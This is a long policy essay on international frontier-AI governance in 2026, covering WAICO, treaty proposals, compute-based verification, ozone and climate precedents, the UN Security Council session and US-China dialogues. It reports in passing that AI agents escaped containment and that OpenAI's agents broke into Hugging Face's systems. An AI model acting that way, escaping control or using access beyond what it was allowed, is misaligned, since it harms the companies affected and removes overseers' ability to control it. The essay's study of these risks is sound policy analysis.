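*Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposed that the network develop into an international agency in five stages. The national institutes would test the new models of 2025, then build up the network. Governments would use the summits to agree on common safeguards, later monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres. The first two stages have partly happened. The third needed the risk thresholds that ministers had promised at Seoul, but the Paris declaration contained none.

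### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China, by contrast, proposed a new international body. Its premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and warned of an AI "monopoly", as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reported. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of that month, bringing the total to 37, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

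The organisation went from proposal to signature faster than most of the bodies that people want to copy:

| Organisation | First formal step | Signature or approval of the founding text | Time between | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | American invitation, September 1944 | December 1944 | 3 months | April 1947 |
| CERN | UNESCO resolution, June 1950 | July 1953 | 37 months | September 1954 |
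| Atomic agency | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | 34 months | July 1957 |
| WAICO | Li's proposal, July 2025 | July 2026 | 12 months | No date in the Chinese announcement |

WAICO and ICAO show that governments do not always need years to write a founding text. Fifty-two governments negotiated ICAO's treaty in about a month, because the war was ending and airlines needed common rules. China had an advantage with WAICO because it could draft a text for states already inclined to accept it.

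TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders of WAICO, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. No major Western democracy signed. Of the founders named in public reports, only China has companies close to the frontier. Any rules WAICO adopted for frontier models would not cover American developers.

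WAICO seems to have no such plans so far. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a project to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries. At the conference that opened the day after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or about 28 for each of the other 36 signatories if all the places went to them. Graylin was still waiting for WAICO's first work programme that summer.

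An organisation like this is easy to join because it requires little of its members. In Downs and colleagues' terms, it has almost no depth. Its quick founding is therefore weak evidence that governments could found an inspectorate as quickly, since an inspectorate would have to look inside the most valuable companies in the world.

The new body may still matter. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Many governments told the UN that they wanted capacity first, and China is offering some. An American official warned that such partnerships lead to dependence on Chinese infrastructure and technical standards (Capelouto, *Token diplomacy*, 2026). The analyst Kyle Chan doubted that China's AI diplomacy had much substance.

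Graylin thinks China wants a rival to the UN's work, but that what WAICO offers would fit well with the UN's work. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers and in technical work on evaluation. This seems sensible because observers would give up little and could see early whether training programmes were becoming technical standards.

Without being prompted, several people Graylin spoke to in Shanghai supported an international standard for safety evaluation, in the style of the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN, but they doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Chinese regulators tend to understand "safety" as control of information, so Graylin expects a proposal about cyber, biological or chemical misuse to get further than one about losing control of AI. Neither existing group could easily set an evaluation standard for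 both countries, since the United States is outside WAICO and China is outside the network of institutes.

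## A binding treaty: whether to ask at once or build towards it

Sunak thought governments should agree on the risks of AI before agreeing on rules. By September 2026, AI agents had escaped containment, and the heads of two leading AI companies were asking the UN Security Council for common standards. Some campaigners wanted governments to skip the remaining steps and ban the most dangerous systems.

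### The case for asking at once

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges them to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, published a longer list the next day. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called on every country to introduce four things immediately:

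- licences that oblige companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that a system is safe and controllable;
- liability for AI companies, including criminal liability for executives, when their systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

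In 2023 the institute asked Sunak for regular meetings, national audits and a working group. Its new list is much stricter, but it is not a draft treaty. Any country could pass the licensing and liability laws alone, and a country with a large market could put real pressure on foreign companies by excluding them from it. With the halt, however, a government that stops its own companies while a rival's continue may only give the rival the lead, so it has good reason to want the rival's promise first.

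Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, also thinks treaty lawyers have work to do. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the company leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts.

The best reason to ask for a binding treaty at once is that treaties take a long time to negotiate. The protection of the ozone layer is one of the quickest cases of a strong treaty growing out of a weak one, and even there the strong treaty came 30 months after the weak one. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow more than 300-fold in 30 months. The trend can't be relied on that far ahead, but even if growth slowed sharply, AI systems would be quite different by the time negotiators finished the treaty.

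Campaigners also worry that no stronger agreement will follow a modest first one. Ministers who have signed something can tell voters they have acted. Companies get used to the weak rules, and diplomats treat the existing wording as the most they need to concede.

This seems to have happened with autonomous weapons. Governments began discussing them in 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where any state can block a decision. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. In September 2026, according to Aguirre's institute, ministers and UN officials were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin.

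The AI summits also produced weaker texts after Seoul, but neither case proves that starting with modest aims was the cause. Military powers that did not want a ban on autonomous weapons would have opposed one in 2014 too, and an early demand would only have revealed their opposition sooner. That might have been useful, since other governments could then have negotiated without them, but it would not have produced a treaty that covered them.

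### Treaties that bind the wrong states, or nobody

Sceptics reply that a treaty binds little if nobody can check it or if the leading states stay out. Both kinds of treaty exist.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promised never to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but they gave no one the power to inspect. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only after scientists began to defect in 1989.

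None of the nine states with nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017. A ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would have a similar weakness. Nearly all its members would be giving up something they could not build anyway, so the ban would have no depth for them, in Downs and colleagues' terms.

Supporters of such treaties answer that they make a weapon disreputable, even among states that never sign. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines had some of this effect. But landmines were of limited use to the strongest armies, while frontier AI is valuable to armies, spy agencies and companies. Disapproval from states without AI companies would probably not outweigh that value.

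Governments may still be right to ask for a binding treaty at once. A failed demand does much less harm than a failed treaty, as long as the host has something smaller ready to sign. But at a first summit, the demand could change who comes. If Britain had proposed a draft treaty in September 2023, it would have had about seven weeks to negotiate it, and some governments might have stayed away.

A ban would also need a definition. Inspectors cannot measure "superintelligence" directly, so the drafters would have to forbid something they can measure.

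### What inspectors could check

Verification has to catch a violation early enough for the other parties to respond. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and they aim to detect the loss of that amount within a month when it is in a form that somebody could quickly turn into a weapon.

The obvious amount to use for AI is the computing in a training run. Suppose a treaty forbids runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a government hides *N* chips from the inspectors. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40 per cent of the time, so it completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The hidden site reaches the limit after

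10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹ × *N*) days.

If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the cheater faces these choices:

| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | About 9 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | About a month |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 megawatts | About 3 days |

The trade-off between speed and concealment favours the inspectors. A site small enough to pass for an ordinary data centre needs most of a year to finish the work. One that finishes in a month uses as much electricity as a small city, so satellites and grid records would probably reveal it.

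The advantage shrinks over time. If engineers halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after three years the 10,000 chips can produce an equally capable model in about five weeks. Faster chips would shorten that time further. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, or count chips as they leave the factory. Counting is feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced chips, but inspectors would still have to find the millions that people have already bought.

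They would also need to know who is using each chip, which an inspector could not learn by counting the chips in a data centre. Chinese customers can rent computing power in some overseas data centres, and on 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on chips in those centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

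Some violations, such as theft, leave no large site to find. The same is true when a company improves a finished model after training or secretly uses it for its own research. A treaty against recursive self-improvement would have to deal with this secret research, which might look from outside like ordinary use of a data centre.

States have accepted intrusive checks before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the other country for years. They checked what came out of the gate but had no right to study how the factory worked. Inspectors might similarly detect a large AI training run by monitoring a data centre's power use and network traffic, without seeing the model. Engineers would have to show that a determined government could not fool the monitoring equipment.

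An AI treaty signed in 2023 would have had no tested system for verifying compliance. Its supporters could say that governments fund verification research only when they need it for a treaty. That is partly true, but governments can also fund the research first, which would cost very little and would not commit them to signing a treaty.

### Ozone: from Vienna to Montreal

People who favour small first steps often cite the effort to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not require them to cut CFCs.

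In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, moving to a full phase-out. Every UN member has since joined, and together they have eliminated nearly all production of the substances it covers.

The Vienna Convention was a more modest first step than anyone had intended. In 1985 the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries asked for a binding ban on spray cans that used CFCs, a ban that several of them already had. The European Community offered a limit on production capacity that its factories would not have reached for years. Each side was asking the other to adopt its existing policy. They could not agree, so they signed the framework and asked the UN Environment Programme to convene talks on a protocol, to be ready by 1987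 if possible.

The governments that asked for more in 1985 did not get it, but they did get a deadline for negotiating rules. The Bletchley summit led to further meetings but set no such deadline.

The negotiators also acted before the science was complete. British researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after the Vienna meeting, but scientists did not firmly establish that CFCs had caused it until after governments had signed the protocol. This counts against Sunak's view that understanding must come before rules. Governments knew enough to see that waiting was risky, and they planned regular scientific reviews so they could correct the rules later.

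Several conditions made a strong treaty possible:

- **Few producers.** A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter.
- **Substitutes.** Chemists expected to find replacements within several years if there was a market for them. DuPont could hope to sell the new chemicals, and came out in favour of international limits in 1986.
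- **Trade measures.** Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stop selling to them. A country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and its customers.
- **Support from the largest economy.** The United States pushed for deep cuts, and the Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to none.
- **Help for poorer countries.** They got ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined after governments had agreed on the fund.

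The drafters also specified that the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. So no country had to act while most of its competitors stayed outside.

The ozone treaty's negotiators also made it easy to tighten. Members can speed up the cuts for substances already on the list without asking every legislature to ratify again. If they cannot reach consensus, a large enough majority can bind the rest. A treaty on frontier AI would need something like this far more than the ozone treaty did, because a fixed limit on computing would be out of date within a few years.

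### Climate: from Rio to Paris

Climate diplomats copied the method. In 1992 they adopted a framework convention, which entered into force two years later. It is a binding treaty, but its main target committed industrial countries only to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000.

The second step was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which industrial countries accepted binding targets to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average from 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China, had no binding targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement on those terms, so President Clinton never submitted the protocol for ratification. George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, and it took effect only in 2005, after Russia ratified it.

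Every country that kept a Kyoto target for the first period met it, some by buying credits from others. Downs and colleagues would give the treaty little credit for this, because the collapse of Soviet-era industry had already cut emissions in Russia and Eastern Europe far below their targets, Canada withdrew before it faced the consequences of missing its own, and the United States never joined. The amendment setting a second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day that period ended.

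In Paris in 2015, governments tried a different design. Nearly all of them now submit a national climate plan every five years, as international law requires, but they are not legally bound to achieve it. This design brought in China, India and the United States, though the United States has since left twice. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level.

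In 23 years, the climate talks moved from a soft target for rich countries to binding targets for them, and then to targets that every country chooses for itself. Participation grew, but states gave up the legal force they had agreed on at Kyoto. The Paris agreement may still have achieved more than Kyoto, because its promises cover most of the world and clean energy has become cheap. But the climate talks give little reason to expect that a framework will harden into binding rules by itself.

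Both treaties began with a framework, but only one led quickly to deep cuts. The framework therefore cannot explain the difference, which probably came from the conditions around it.

### Which conditions frontier AI shares

Frontier AI resembles ozone in some ways and climate in others, and it adds a military problem that neither had to the same degree.

| Condition | Ozone in 1987 | Climate | Frontier AI in 2026 |
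|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the problem | A few chemical companies | Nearly every business and household | A few AI companies, dependent on even fewer chip makers |
| Substitutes | Close to ready | Expensive in 1997, much cheaper now | Safer tools, with less ability to work alone |
| Trade measures | Ban on trade with non-members | Hardly any | Practical for chips, difficult for software |
| Position of the United States | Pushed for cuts | Rejected Kyoto, left Paris | Rejects new global rules |
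| Military value | Very little | Some | High |
| What inspectors can measure | Output of known factories | Emissions, through estimates | Chips and electricity, but not abilities |

The small number of AI producers improves the prospects for a treaty more than any other factor. Two governments have authority over nearly all the frontier companies, and a few others control essential parts of the chip supply chain. In principle, this makes AI much easier to negotiate about than oil and coal.

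It is more doubtful that AI companies have a substitute to sell. Aguirre says that they can build controllable AI tools that cure diseases and drive scientific discovery, without continuing the race to replace people. If he is right, an AI company could give up the dangerous systems and still have plenty to sell, as DuPont could. But DuPont's customers could use a different gas to cool a refrigerator, whereas many customers of AI companies want a system that can do a person's job unsupervised, which is close to the property campaigners want to limit.

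Trade measures would work for hardware, but the ozone treaty offers a discouraging precedent for applying them to products made with AI. Its members considered banning imports of goods, such as some electronics, that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. Customs officers would have the same trouble recognising products made with an unlicensed model.

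An entry-into-force rule like the Montreal Protocol's could be useful, since the United States and China each fear being the only one to hold back. The UN panel put the American share of computing power in the largest AI supercomputers at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15. A treaty that took effect once its members held two thirds of the total would need the United States but not China. A threshold above 85 per cent would require both, so each could ratify without fear of being bound alone. However, either country could then keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

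The American position is the largest difference from 1987. The United States led the ozone talks because it had already restricted CFCs at home and wanted its competitors to do the same. If Congress passed strict rules for frontier AI, American companies would have a similar reason to want a treaty. Domestic law may be a better route to a treaty than another declaration, which fits Aguirre's decision to address his demands to individual countries.

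### The Security Council session

On 23 September 2026 France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The speakers included Bengio, Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer.

*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports what the executives wanted. Amodei said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both wanted safeguards to stop AI from becoming too powerful to control and said no single company or country should hold all of AI's power. The executives also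 called for better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre's institute.

These requests stop well short of a ban on superintelligence. The one about biological weapons is the easiest to turn into law, because hardly any government wants terrorists to have help making them. The UN Security Council could also act faster than states could agree a treaty. In 2004 it required all UN members to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and no country had to ratify the decision for it to be binding. The Council could in principle do the same for AI models that help people make such weapons, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution.

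Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI did not justify either a pause in its development or new international rules to limit it. Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

China was not offering limits either. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Chinese ambassador Fu Cong said that all countries should be free to choose their own AI technology, warned against cliques that force others to take sides, and promoted open-source models. Open models make access fairer, but they are hard to fit into a treaty that limits dangerous systems, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

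Britain promised to try again when it leads the G20 in 2027. It will put the control of AI at the centre of the discussions and seek a single set of global standards for safe development. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that the executives were "telling us in stark terms" that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster.

This is more than Sunak asked for in 2023, and the G20 is a sensible place to try, since both leading AI powers belong to it. But the G20 works by consensus and does not usually write treaties. Three weeks earlier, its innovation ministers had adopted principles that favour existing rules over new ones. Britain could still get something useful from it, such as common tests that several national laws could cite, but it would have to win over a White House that had just refused in public.

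Without waiting for the large powers, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that same week in declaring that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's institute. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI, "but it hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

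Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on the day of the Council's meeting. He and Trump had met in Beijing in May and would meet again in Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the Beijing and Washington meetings together led to an agreement to improve communication on AI risks.

The first practical proposal came three days before Xi arrived. On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

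Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described these talks as the countries' first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI risk outside those consultations, in Geneva in May 2024 under Joe Biden, but that meeting did not lead to a regular series.

Before the Washington summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The leaders still agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and on a channel for reporting incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus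 on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

The American side calls the new talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese release still used the older term. CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though it quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

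Three days after the visit, a reporter asked a Chinese spokesman whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He said that the UN should remain the main channel and that China would keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The two governments gave different descriptions of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails", but admitted that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would develop joint guardrails, the Russian agency RIA Novosti reported.

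Trump reported an agreement on guardrails, but the official Chinese account does not mention any. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that both countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks, and should keep AI under human control at all times. The article attributes no reply on AI to Trump.

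| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, September | A proposal for notifying each other of AI incidents | A first dialogue on AI within the trade talks |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents; a shared term, "super intelligence" | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", undefined; people involved in major military decisions | Closer coordination on safety; AI always under human control |

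Although Trump had shown enthusiasm for guardrails, he said on the day he met Xi that he opposed strong regulations to control superintelligence and would not allow them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches.

Bessent made the most specific claim, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If China confirms this, the agreement will go further than the understanding Xi reached with Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still be very hard to verify, since an outsider cannot tell from an attack whether an officer or a program approved it. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese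 models.

Mutual suspicion between the United States and China is a large obstacle to a treaty. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observed before the Washington summit that each country sees the other as the problem.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the governments were beginning their talks on how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). In a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the round as due that month. China's commerce ministry announced that a new trade board had met by video on 13 November, and could have mentioned a session on AI in that announcement if one had already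 happened.

A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Without an agreed threshold, each side can decide that its own embarrassing accidents do not count. Companies might also not tell their governments in time. OpenAI's engineers, for example, took about two months to understand the traffic they first noticed in May 2026.

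Chinese negotiators appear to know this. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the talks as saying that the September meeting was too short for specifics. It suggests that the Chinese and US governments first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that his state could try out cooperation first while Washington moved slowly.

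An incident channel is a good first step for rivals, because both gain from an early warning and neither has to slow its companies down. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. They had been negotiating the treaty for years, and the hotline did not produce it, but they were able to negotiate both at the same time.

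The American and Chinese governments, however, have accepted much less than the parties to the Vienna Convention did. They have no legal text or list of things to control, and no date for negotiating either. Abiri argues that their next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has put the same subject on the American agenda, so it may be the most promising one for a first rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, just before Britain takes over the G20 presidency.
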